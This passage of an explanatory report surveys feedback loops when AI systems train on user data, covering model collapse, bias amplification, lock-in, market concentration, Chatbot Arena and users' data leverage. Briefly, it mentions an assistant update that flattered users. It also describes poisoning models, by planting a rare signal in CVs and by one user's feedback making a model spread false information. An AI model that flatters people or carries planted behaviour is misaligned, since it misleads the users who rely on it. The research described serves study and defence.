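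They also proved that stable models are close to the most accurate ones when people react only weakly and the loss meets some further conditions. For stronger reactions, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error on the data it produces.

A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), notes that repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails. Large neural networks don't generally satisfy strong convexity, so an operator can't use the theorem to predict whether retraining a chat model will converge. It might converge anyway, and the resulting model might still be poor. Suppose an assistant answers Hindi speakers in English, and many of them switch to English or leave. The logs would then show little demand for Hindi, and a model that handled Hindi badly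 would fit the logs well.

### Model collapse

Language models both learn from and produce text, so a new model can train directly on an older one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that doing this indiscriminately makes models lose rare content first and eventually most of their variety. They called this model collapse.

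Chance alone can remove a fact from a model's outputs. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000, and a model writes 10,000 sentences for its successor to learn from. Even if the model has learned that frequency exactly, there is about a 37% chance that none of its sentences contains the fact. A successor trained only on those sentences cannot recover it. Imperfect training adds further errors, which later generations can inherit.

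Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text and then training each later generation on text generated by the previous one. The models got worse at predicting the original text, and later generations wrote sentences that the first would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

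Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that model collapse arises mainly from throwing old data away. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set, and either replaced the old stories or added the new ones to them before training the next model. Error rose in every round when the old stories were replaced, but stayed level or fell when they were kept. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic too. Keeping old data also held error roughly constant in models of molecules, but in models that generated faces, error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

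They also proved a version of this result for linear models. If each generation's data replaces the last, errors add up at a constant rate, so ten generations produce about ten times as much additional error as one. If data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and successive generations add error in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The total additional error therefore never exceeds 1.65 times what the first generation added.

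Later theoretical work qualifies this. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that mixing in real data doesn't generally remove the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulation prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that other models can collapse despite it.

Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment on images, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers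 deleting all their old data, but that the loss of rare content is a real threat. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their conclusion isn't entirely independent.

Operators that train on deployment data usually filter the model outputs they use. Meta, for example, kept only the responses that its reward model scored highly. Filtering removes many errors, but it can't restore missing rare content, and it may remove more of it if the reward model undervalues unusual answers. Shumailov and colleagues argue that records of genuine human interactions will become more valuable as AI text fills the web. This favours deployment data, although the assistant wrote much of the text in any chat log.

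### People who pick up a model's bias

Keeping human data is less useful if the judgements of the people who produce it have shifted towards the model's outputs. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this effect in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the main experiment, 50 people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time. Noise in the answers explains much of this amplification. When the researchers trained the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time, because always guessing the more common label is the best strategy when the pictures don't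 help predict the label. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight bias, it didn't amplify the bias.

New participants then judged faces and saw another answer after giving their own. Each of these groups had 50 people:

| Source of the other answers | What participants were told | "More sad" at the start | "More sad" at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
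| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change | No significant change |

These figures are for participants' first answers, given before they saw the other answer, so people had learned the bias and weren't just copying. The AI's more consistent answers and the "AI" label both contributed.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a set of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points shifted their estimates by 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more, although the biased one affected them just as much.

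A third experiment, with 100 participants, used pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

The experiments show that an AI can amplify people's bias and that people can absorb an AI's bias. But the researchers didn't retrain the AI on data from the people it had influenced, so they didn't show that the bias keeps growing with each round. They also don't know how long the effect lasts.

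### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, considered what would happen if this loop continued. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate the same quantity. The AI learns from people's beliefs, and people treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. Everyone therefore counts the same evidence more than once and becomes too confident. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

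(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating another's belief as equal to one's own. With 100 people, the group crosses the threshold once both weights exceed 0.1.

Whether millions of users are enough to meet this condition depends on how the weights change as the group grows. If the AI just averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and other independent evidence work against the feedback.

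They also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played both 100 people and an authority that had read all their opinions. The people repeatedly consulted the authority, and on four controversial topics the group moved close to one end of the range of opinion. But language models told to trust an authority may defer to it more readily than people would.

The researchers also analysed real use in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could test, though other measures gave mixed results for one update. Among the most active 1% of users, updates appeared to reduce variety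 on all six measures, but only two of these effects were statistically significant.

The logs are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different tasks or answer in a different style, and either could change what people write without any feedback through training.

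Position bias is the only effect in this section with strong evidence from products in use. The evidence for self-confirming patrols and the full lock-in loop comes from models and simulations, and the evidence for model collapse comes from training experiments that were simpler than commercial practice. There is good laboratory evidence that people tend to absorb an AI's bias, and the Stable Diffusion result makes it likely that some of this happens outside the laboratory.

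### Breaking the loop

The most direct remedy is random exploration, in which the system occasionally chooses an option other than the one it ranks highest. A search engine can swap two results, a police force can send some patrols to random districts, and a chat assistant can offer its second-best reply. This gives the operator data it would otherwise have missed. Exploration makes the service slightly worse for the users affected, but the experiment by Joachims and colleagues suggests that a small share of traffic can be enough. Random exploration isn't suitable where a bad choice could be dangerous, such as a risky overtaking manoeuvre by a self-driving car, so developers have to explore such choices in simulation.

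An operator can test whether a model is changing its users by keeping a randomly chosen group on an older version for several months, then comparing their requests and beliefs with those of users who received updates. A one-week A/B test of engagement would miss slow changes. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run such trials, and suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because users on the older version also read AI text elsewhere and talk to people who use the new one. The operator would still need to give the group on the older version urgent safety fixes.

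Operators also need data that doesn't depend on the system's choices, such as expert labels, residents' crime reports or text from before a model's release. They should keep some of it for testing rather than train on all of it. Using expert labels, researchers found that better click predictions on Baidu's data were not the progress they had seemed. These sources have their own biases, so an operator learns most by investigating why they differ from its deployment data.

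All the weighting methods require a record of how likely the system was to show each option. An operator that randomises its choices can save these probabilities as it goes. If it doesn't, it has to estimate them later from the same biased data it wants to correct.

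## Whether the loop concentrates influence in a few operators

The leading operator will eventually have nearly the whole market if each turn of the data flywheel widens its lead, but rivals will catch up if each turn narrows it. The outcome depends on how much the data improves the system and how readily people switch to a better one.

### How a lead grows or shrinks

A simple illustration combines these two factors. Suppose two operators are on the same learning curve, with error falling as *N*^(−β), and the leader has *R* times as much data. The rival then makes *R*^β times as many errors. Suppose also that the ratio of their users equals the ratio of their errors raised to a power *k*, which measures how strongly people favour the more accurate system. The leader then has *R*^(β*k*) times as many users and, if every user supplies the same amount of data, *R*^(β*k*) times as much data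 in the next round.

| β*k* | Data ratio at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 9 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 45 to 1 |

The lead grows only if β*k* is above 1. If β is 0.1, *k* has to be above 10, which means a rival making 25% more errors would have less than a ninth of the leader's users. Few people are that sensitive to quality, and Allcott and colleagues found no clear loss of users even when they made Bing's results worse. By this reasoning, Google's lead in search should have been shrinking for years, but it has lasted, probably because of habit and default settings, which the illustration leaves out.

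The illustration also assumes that data becomes worthless after one round, that both operators have equally good methods, and that enough data could remove every error. If data kept its value, the ratio would change more slowly. If some errors were unavoidable, the two systems would become harder to tell apart as both improved. The illustration has no prices, so an entrant can't attract users by selling at a loss.

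### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) analyse a model that includes prices and lets firms learn at different rates. They distinguish across-user learning, in which one person's data improves the product for everyone, from within-user learning, in which it improves the product only for that person. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's speed helps it predict traffic for the others. A Nest thermostat mostly learns the habits of the household that owns it.

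In the 2020 working paper, Hagiu and Wright have an incumbent and an entrant compete over an endless series of periods. A firm's product is worth *s* + *f*(*N*) to a customer, where *s* is its value without any learning, *N* is the amount of past use and *f* is the value the firm has learned to add. All customers choose the better deal, so one firm wins the whole market in each period. Either firm may sell below cost to gain data. The winner is the firm with the higher value of

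*s* + (1 − δ) × [*f*(*N*) + δ*f*(*N* + 1) + δ²*f*(*N* + 2) + …]

where δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The second part is a weighted average of what learning adds now and what it would add later if the firm kept winning.

Suppose the two products have the same *s*. The incumbent's data adds 10 to the value of its product and can't add any more. The entrant has no data, but its better algorithm would add 4 after one period, 8 after two and 12 from the third onwards. If δ is 0.9, the entrant's average is 9.8 and the incumbent wins. If δ is 0.95, the entrant's average is 10.8, and it wins by selling at a loss while it learns. An entrant with less data can therefore take the market if it has better methods and patient investors.

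The result depends on prices. If both products had to be free and learning was purely across users, people would choose whichever was better today, and the incumbent would win by 10 to 0. Free chat assistants are somewhat like this, although an entrant can still subsidise users with a more expensive model or higher usage limits.

Within-user learning has the same condition for winning but affects customers differently. A customer whose thermostat has learned their habits loses that learning by switching, and the loss grows with use. Sensible customers anticipate this and demand a better deal at the start, so the winner earns less than it would with across-user learning. According to Hagiu and Wright in *Is knowledge power?*, within-user learning also gives a firm no advantage in attracting new customers.

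An incumbent is hardest to displace when its product has both across-user and within-user learning. Hagiu and Wright consider two free products that start with no data. With only across-user learning, people could try either product and switch later without losing anything. With only within-user learning, nobody would care what others chose. With both, each person wants to start with the product that everyone else will use, because switching later means losing what the first product has learned about them. The better product can then lose because people expect others to choose the incumbent. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this, even though Bing is free to try.

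### When a market tips

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, two firms take turns investing in quality, and user data makes improvements cheaper. Raising quality by *x* costs

γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *D*)

where *D* is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovation and α is the importance of data. With γ = 1 and α = 0.4, which are values from one of their simulations, an improvement of 0.5 costs 0.145 for a firm with 90% of the users and 0.305 for a firm with 10%. The smaller firm pays about twice as much for the same progress.

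Given enough time, almost any initial difference in quality makes the market tip, meaning that one firm ends up with all the users. A small lead makes the next improvement cheaper, which increases the lead. When data is important enough (α of at least 0.5), the losing firm never returns. The winner then has little reason to innovate, because it already has every customer and could cheaply outdo a rival that tried to return. Its data then mainly keeps rivals out. In a version of the model where quality decays over time, the winner keeps investing, but only a little.

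In this model, a new firm that also relies on data starts with none, and to succeed it generally has to win more than half the market with its first product. A firm with much cheaper methods can succeed with a smaller initial share, but some firms with better technology than the incumbent would still fail or never enter.

The model's most important assumption is that quality can rise without limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had an upper limit, a smaller firm that kept some customers could catch up once the leader had little left to improve. Cliqz's search results seemed to reach such a limit for popular queries, but not for rare ones. The tipping argument is therefore stronger for products that have to handle many unusual cases.

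### The case that data advantages are overstated

Manne and Auer (2024) argue in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* that the rise of generative AI contradicts this kind of theory. Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon had enormous amounts of user data and more than a decade of experience with AI, yet start-ups such as OpenAI and Midjourney took the lead. They also point out that few studies have measured how much data protects incumbents. Firms use data to make products better or cheaper, they add, so calling it a barrier to entry comes close to treating competition as a barrier.

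Their example is strong evidence that a large stock of data from one product doesn't guarantee success in another, but it is weaker evidence about data from the same product. In 2022 the big platforms had search queries, social posts and purchase histories, but relatively few long conversations between people and a capable assistant. Hagiu and Wright describe a similar case, in which the founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email, said that Google had no useful data for this task despite running Gmail and Google Calendar, because none of its data showed how people negotiate with an automated agent.

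OpenAI soon had more conversations with users than anyone else, so a better test is whether other companies could still catch up after that.

### Chat assistants since ChatGPT

Google's Gemini arrived after ChatGPT and now has an audience of roughly similar size. Claude competes with both on quality despite having far fewer consumer users. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed ones. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the winner stops improving its product. An AI operator that did the same would soon lose its lead in quality.

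People can also use more than one assistant, which spreads the data across operators. If 90 people use one assistant and 10 use another, the first has nine times as many users. If 20 of the 90 start using the second as well, without using the first any less, the first has only three times as many users, 90 to 30. Those 20 people are also in a good position to notice which assistant is better.

Rivals can also copy some of what a leader has learned. Hagiu and Wright note that data gives less protection when the resulting improvements are visible, and anyone who uses an assistant can see its answers. A rival can collect thousands of these answers and train its own model to imitate them, although the leading companies' terms forbid this. But Kleine Buening and colleagues found that imitating logged answers made one of their models much worse. Copying helps only when the answers are better than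 those the rival's model already writes, and it doesn't reveal which answers users rejected.

Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, likewise argues that public datasets and open models make it harder for a company to use data to build an unassailable position, unless the data is unique. But he expects customised language models to make switching expensive for companies. A firm's version of ChatGPT Enterprise improves as its employees use it, and it is unclear how easily the firm could transfer those improvements to Claude.

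An assistant that remembers a person's earlier conversations creates similar switching costs for consumers. Some are probably small, because a new assistant could quickly learn that someone prefers short answers. Rebuilding two years of notes on a person's research project or medical history would take much longer. People with long conversation histories are therefore the least likely to switch, and their conversations may be among the most informative.

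Large companies can also gain users without having a better model. Google, Meta and Microsoft can place their assistants in phones, messaging apps and office software that people already use, while a new company has to persuade each person to install its assistant. The large companies can then train on the resulting conversations wherever the settings allow it.

On balance, this market looks more like a race among a few companies than a shift towards a single winner. Hagiu and Wright judge in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those of a messaging app that people join because their friends use it. There are still few leading operators, but the cost of computing power is probably at least as important a reason for this as user data.

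### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

One dispute over access to user data concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a widely followed ranking, and the prompts give developers fresh examples of what people ask. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and concluded that a few companies got most of the benefit.

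| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models combined | 8.9% |

Singh and colleagues identify several reasons for the imbalance. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in more than 3.3%. Developers who ran their models on their own servers received every prompt sent to them, while others could often request only a fifth of the data. Some companies also tested many unreleased versions at once. Meta had 27 on the site before it released Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues tried this, three versions collected about three times as many prompts as one.

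To measure how much Arena data helped, the researchers fine-tuned a small model three times, with the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data each time. They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
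|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data made the model much better at answering Arena prompts and slightly worse on MMLU. Part of the gain may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. The experiment supports the claim that deployment data helps a model serve the kind of people who supplied it, but doesn't show that the data makes a model more capable in general.

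LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these points. It says that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena, and that a figure of 8.8% for open-source models leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. But the two open categories in Singh and colleagues' estimates add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total. The organisers also say that they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test unreleased versions if there is capacity. Showing the best models more often may be reasonable, but it creates a small feedback loop because the developers who are already ahead receive the most new prompts.

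The organisers' objection to the training experiment is stronger. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment didn't measure a gain in votes from real visitors. Singh and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that ArenaHard scores closely track the Arena's rankings. That is true across existing models, but training on Arena data might not raise both equally.

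The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains by testing many versions and publishing only the best. The organisers estimate the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win about 51.6% of comparisons against an otherwise equal model, and expect it to disappear as new votes arrive. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the organisers didn't address this practice in their first reply, on social media. The organisers later promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

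Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They disclose that Cohere began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared less often than closed ones. The researchers therefore have a stake in the outcome, as the organisers do in defending their ranking.

### Influence without a monopoly

Market share is an incomplete measure of an operator's influence. A company with most of the users might be unable to change what they do because they would leave at the first annoyance, while a company with a tenth of the users might have considerable influence over each of them.

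Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring this influence directly. A firm's performative power is

*P* = the maximum over *f* of the average over users of E[dist(*z*, *z_f*)]

where *z* is a person's current behaviour, *z_f* is how the same person would behave if the firm took action *f*, and dist measures the difference. E is the expected value, which allows for chance. If the behaviour is minutes of use per day, and the most effective change available to the firm would add 10 minutes for half of its users and subtract 10 for the rest, *P* is 10. The average time spent wouldn't change, but the firm would still have altered everyone's day.

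This definition doesn't require deciding which companies belong to the same market, which is often difficult with free digital products. Ordinary A/B tests can also set a lower limit on *P*, because *P* refers to the most effective action and so is at least as large as the effect of any single action. Version 11 of the model behind Meta's AI characters raised average engagement among active users by 18.2%, so Meta's power over this behaviour was at least that large.

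Hardt and colleagues use performative power to distinguish learning from steering. A firm learns when it adapts its predictions to what people already do, and steers when it changes what people do to make them more predictable or profitable, for example by recommending addictive clips on a video site. The researchers prove that a firm with little performative power gains almost nothing by steering rather than just learning from its data.

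In their theoretical model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, while competition and outside alternatives reduce it. Two firms with interchangeable products can end up with no power, because people leave whichever firm asks more of them. This result assumes that people notice and dislike what a firm is doing. Users of chat assistants often do neither. ChatGPT had capable competitors when OpenAI released its sycophantic update, but the company withdrew the update before competition had time to have much effect. Competition might not have helped, since flattery made participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more willing to return.

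*P* is also an average per person, so it doesn't reflect how many people an operator reaches. In a market of two billion people, an operator with only a 10% share decides what to record, label and reward for a system that 200 million people use. If it gives slightly more weight to thumbs-up ratings, it can make the answers a little more flattering for all of them.

### When competitors behave alike

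Having several operators also helps less if their systems behave similarly. Competition hasn't produced as wide a range of responses as people want, judging by Zhang, Milli and colleagues' comparison of 21 models. A shared ranking may add to the similarity, because companies competing for votes on the Arena are trying to please the same visitors, who are disproportionately software developers. In one sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

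Many businesses may also rely on the same system, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can make decisions worse overall even when the shared system is more accurate than what it replaced. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own manager's ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

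Suppose that one of three candidates is good and the other two are equally bad. The rankings place the good candidate as follows:

| Source of ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either manager | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Algorithm | 55% | 25% | 20% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them gets the good candidate 80% of the time. If both rely on their managers, the first firm hires the good candidate half of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's manager ranks the two people left afresh and picks the good one 65% of the time. One of the firms therefore gets the good candidate 82.5% of the time.

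Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. If its competitor uses the algorithm, a firm has a 40% chance of hiring the good candidate with the algorithm and a 39.6% chance with its own manager. If its competitor relies on a manager, the chances are 44.4% with the algorithm and 41.3% with its own manager. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm, and both do worse than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, for any level of manager accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that would produce this result. A much more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off.

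The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on how large such losses can get. The paper extends the model to any number of firms and sources of advice, and shows that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as the one that results when each firm acts in its own interest. In the example, the best arrangement, in which one firm uses the algorithm and the other relies on its manager, succeeds 84% of the time, 1.05 times as often as when both use the algorithm. The limit requires each ranking to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If an algorithm is systematically biased, the loss can be larger.

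This limit applies to the total value of the people hired, so it doesn't protect a good candidate whom the algorithm wrongly ranks last. Separate managers might disagree about that person, so a second firm could hire them after the first turned them down, but firms that share the algorithm all reject them for the same reason. Similarly, a bank's app, an insurer's website and a clinic's booking service could all give the same person poor help if their assistants are built on one operator's model and its training data contained few people like them.

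## What users can change through their own data

When an assistant serves people badly, they can complain or switch to another one. Because operators train on what their users do, users can also try to influence a system through their data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to do this: withholding data, deliberately altering it, or giving it to a competitor.

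### Data strikes

In a data strike, many people act together to withhold or delete their data to win a concession, such as a better privacy policy. Unlike a boycott, a strike doesn't require them to give up the service. For example, customers of an online shop could keep buying from it but use private browsing windows and leave no ratings.

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes by users of a film recommendation system. They used two public datasets, one with a million ratings from about 6,000 people and another 20 times as large. They deleted the ratings of randomly chosen users, retrained the system, and measured how well it still picked out films that people liked. Strikers could still use the system, but it ranked films for them by average rating, without personalisation. The table shows how much of the benefit of personalisation was lost when 30% of users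 went on strike.

| Loss of personalisation benefit | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, the strikers themselves bore about 30 of the 37 points of damage, because they made up 30% of users and lost all their personalisation. Other users would hardly have noticed. It took a strike by 77% of users to hurt the others as much as in the smaller dataset.

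A boycott did far more damage than a strike. The personalised system found 77.4% of the films that people in the smaller dataset liked. A 30% strike lowered this to 76.7%, while a 30% boycott lowered it to 53.9%, because a system finds nothing for people who have left. Vincent and colleagues argue that small differences in recommendations can still be worth a lot of money to a company like Netflix.

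Small strikes are weak because the remaining data repeats most of what the strikers' data contained. On the learning curve used for search engines, withholding a share *s* of the data multiplies errors by (1 − *s*)^(−β):

| Data withheld | Extra errors if β = 0.1 | Extra errors if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 41% |

A 30% strike against Netflix would have needed about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. Vincent and colleagues considered 30% realistic because surveys had found that about that share of consumers in Europe and the United States had boycotted or chosen a product for political reasons. But joining a strike against the same company at the same time as everyone else is a much bigger commitment. One person acting alone has no visible effect. MIT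 Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a woman who cut herself off from the tech giants for six miserable weeks, which they didn't notice.

Strikers can have more effect by concentrating on one kind of content. When half of the horror fans in the simulation went on strike, recommendations for the remaining horror fans lost about seven times as much accuracy as those for everyone else, which might help a rival horror site attract them. The loss was still only 0.24%, and results for small groups were erratic. When half of the artists went on strike, recommendations for the other artists slightly improved.

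### Changing data together

A much smaller group can influence a model if its members agree on what to change. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, consider a firm that trains on a whole population's data while a share α of that population follows a common plan. The firm learns from the mixture

*P* = α × *P*\* + (1 − α) × *P*₀

where *P*₀ is the data people would ordinarily produce and *P*\* is the participants' data after they have followed the plan. In the simplest plan, participants add an unusual signal to their data, such as a rare formatting mark in a CV, and pair it with the label they want. They succeed if the model then gives that label to anyone who uses the signal.

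The main result is that a group needs fewer participants when its signal is rarer in ordinary data, because it only has to outnumber the other people who use that signal. Suppose that a platform has 100,000 CVs and ten of them already contain the mark. If another 100 freelancers add it and label themselves web developers, they supply 100 of the 110 marked CVs, or 91%, although they are only 0.1% of the platform. A model that predicts the most likely label will learn to associate the mark with web developers.

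The researchers tested this in over 2,000 training runs on nearly 30,000 real CVs from a freelance platform, using a small language model that tagged each CV with IT skills. When participants could change both the text and the skill labels, they controlled the model's predictions for marked CVs by changing fewer than 125 CVs, less than 0.5% of the training data. When they could change only the text, they needed to change about 10% of the CVs that already had the target skill, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model listed the target skill but didn't reliably rank it first. Changing only the text is probably closer to what most users can do, since they often can't change labels.

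A group can also try to make a model ignore a piece of information, such as the length of a video. The more that information helps to predict the outcome, the more people the group needs, so users have the least power over the patterns the model relies on most.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that changing one music playlist has little effect, but that enough listeners acting together can make little-known artists more visible while largely preserving other people's recommendations. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that participants' mistakes weaken a coordinated campaign, so organisers may have to choose between a larger group and a better coordinated one. When several groups try to influence the same model, their success depends on their sizes and how well their aims agree, according to *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025). *A Statistical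 Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) finds that success falls sharply when the groups' goals partly conflict.

Users of some systems have little leverage. For example, ride-hailing apps match drivers with passengers, and drivers have little or no leverage when there are too many of them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*.

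Groups also have to persuade people to join when outsiders share the benefits. Let *S* be the benefit to each member, *c* the cost of joining, and γ the share of the benefit that outsiders get anyway. Hardt and colleagues show that joining is worthwhile only if *S* − *c* > γ*S*, which means

*S* > *c*/(1 − γ)

Suppose full success is worth 1 to each member, members give up 0.1 by joining, and outsiders get 80% of the benefit. A self-interested person would then join only if the group were more than half successful (*S* > 0.5), so someone has to pay or persuade the first members.

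### Manipulation and filters

The same mathematics applies whether the users are underpaid freelancers or people promoting a scam. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user's feedback could make a model give false information to everyone. They tested small open models in a simulated training process, so the result doesn't show how well this would work against a commercial assistant. They urge operators to be more careful with unfiltered feedback.

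Operators therefore have good reason to filter what users send them, but a filter can stop a legitimate campaign as easily as a fraudulent one. If the platform in the CV example removes 95 of the 100 altered CVs, five remain alongside the ten ordinary ones, and the group will probably fail. Vincent and colleagues point out in *Data Leverage* that altered data has the same effect as a data strike if the operator detects and deletes it. Here, the strike would involve fewer than 0.1% of users and have almost no effect.

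Filters can also discard sincere feedback from people who aren't campaigning for anything. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to keep only the complaints that would matter to anyone asking the same question, which removed about half of them. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of the model's verdicts, disagreed with 7.3% and couldn't judge the rest. The filter therefore applied the researchers' rule fairly accurately, but an operator with a different rule could keep complaints about personal taste, or discard complaints from anyone who disagrees with most other users, as Meta did for BlenderBot 3x.

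### Giving data to a competitor

Because training data has diminishing returns, a strike that withholds 5% of an operator's data has little effect if the operator has plenty, while a newcomer with almost none can improve a great deal if users donate that 5% to it. Donors can keep using the original service, because two companies can train on copies of the same data.

Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated this with a large company that had a full dataset and a small one that had only what users gave it. They measured the small company's progress as

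(small company's score − baseline) / (large company's score − baseline)

where the baseline is the score of a system with very little data. If the baseline is 50%, the large company scores 100% and the small one 70%, the small company has made 40% of the large company's improvement. The table shows what share of users had to contribute for it to reach three levels.

| Task | 50% of the improvement | 80% | 90% |
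|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicting film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Classifying images | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

When 30% of users also deleted their data from the large company, the small company's relative score rose by at most another five percentage points.

These figures are for models that are cheap to train. A newcomer competing with ChatGPT would also need enormous computing power, and Vincent and Hecht acknowledge that very large language models may be too expensive to study in this way. For the two recommendation tasks, the results apply only to people who contributed data. Anyone else would get unpersonalised recommendations until they supplied their own.

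### Public collections of conversations

Users can also give their conversations to a public collection that any developer may use, subject to its terms. The largest include *WildChat* (2024), *LMSYS-Chat-1M* and the ShareLM collection, which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) describe in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*. The French government runs another, *compar:IA* (2026), which works like Chatbot Arena.

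| Collection | Size | Source of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1 million conversations at first; a later release is named for its 4.8 million | People who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT |
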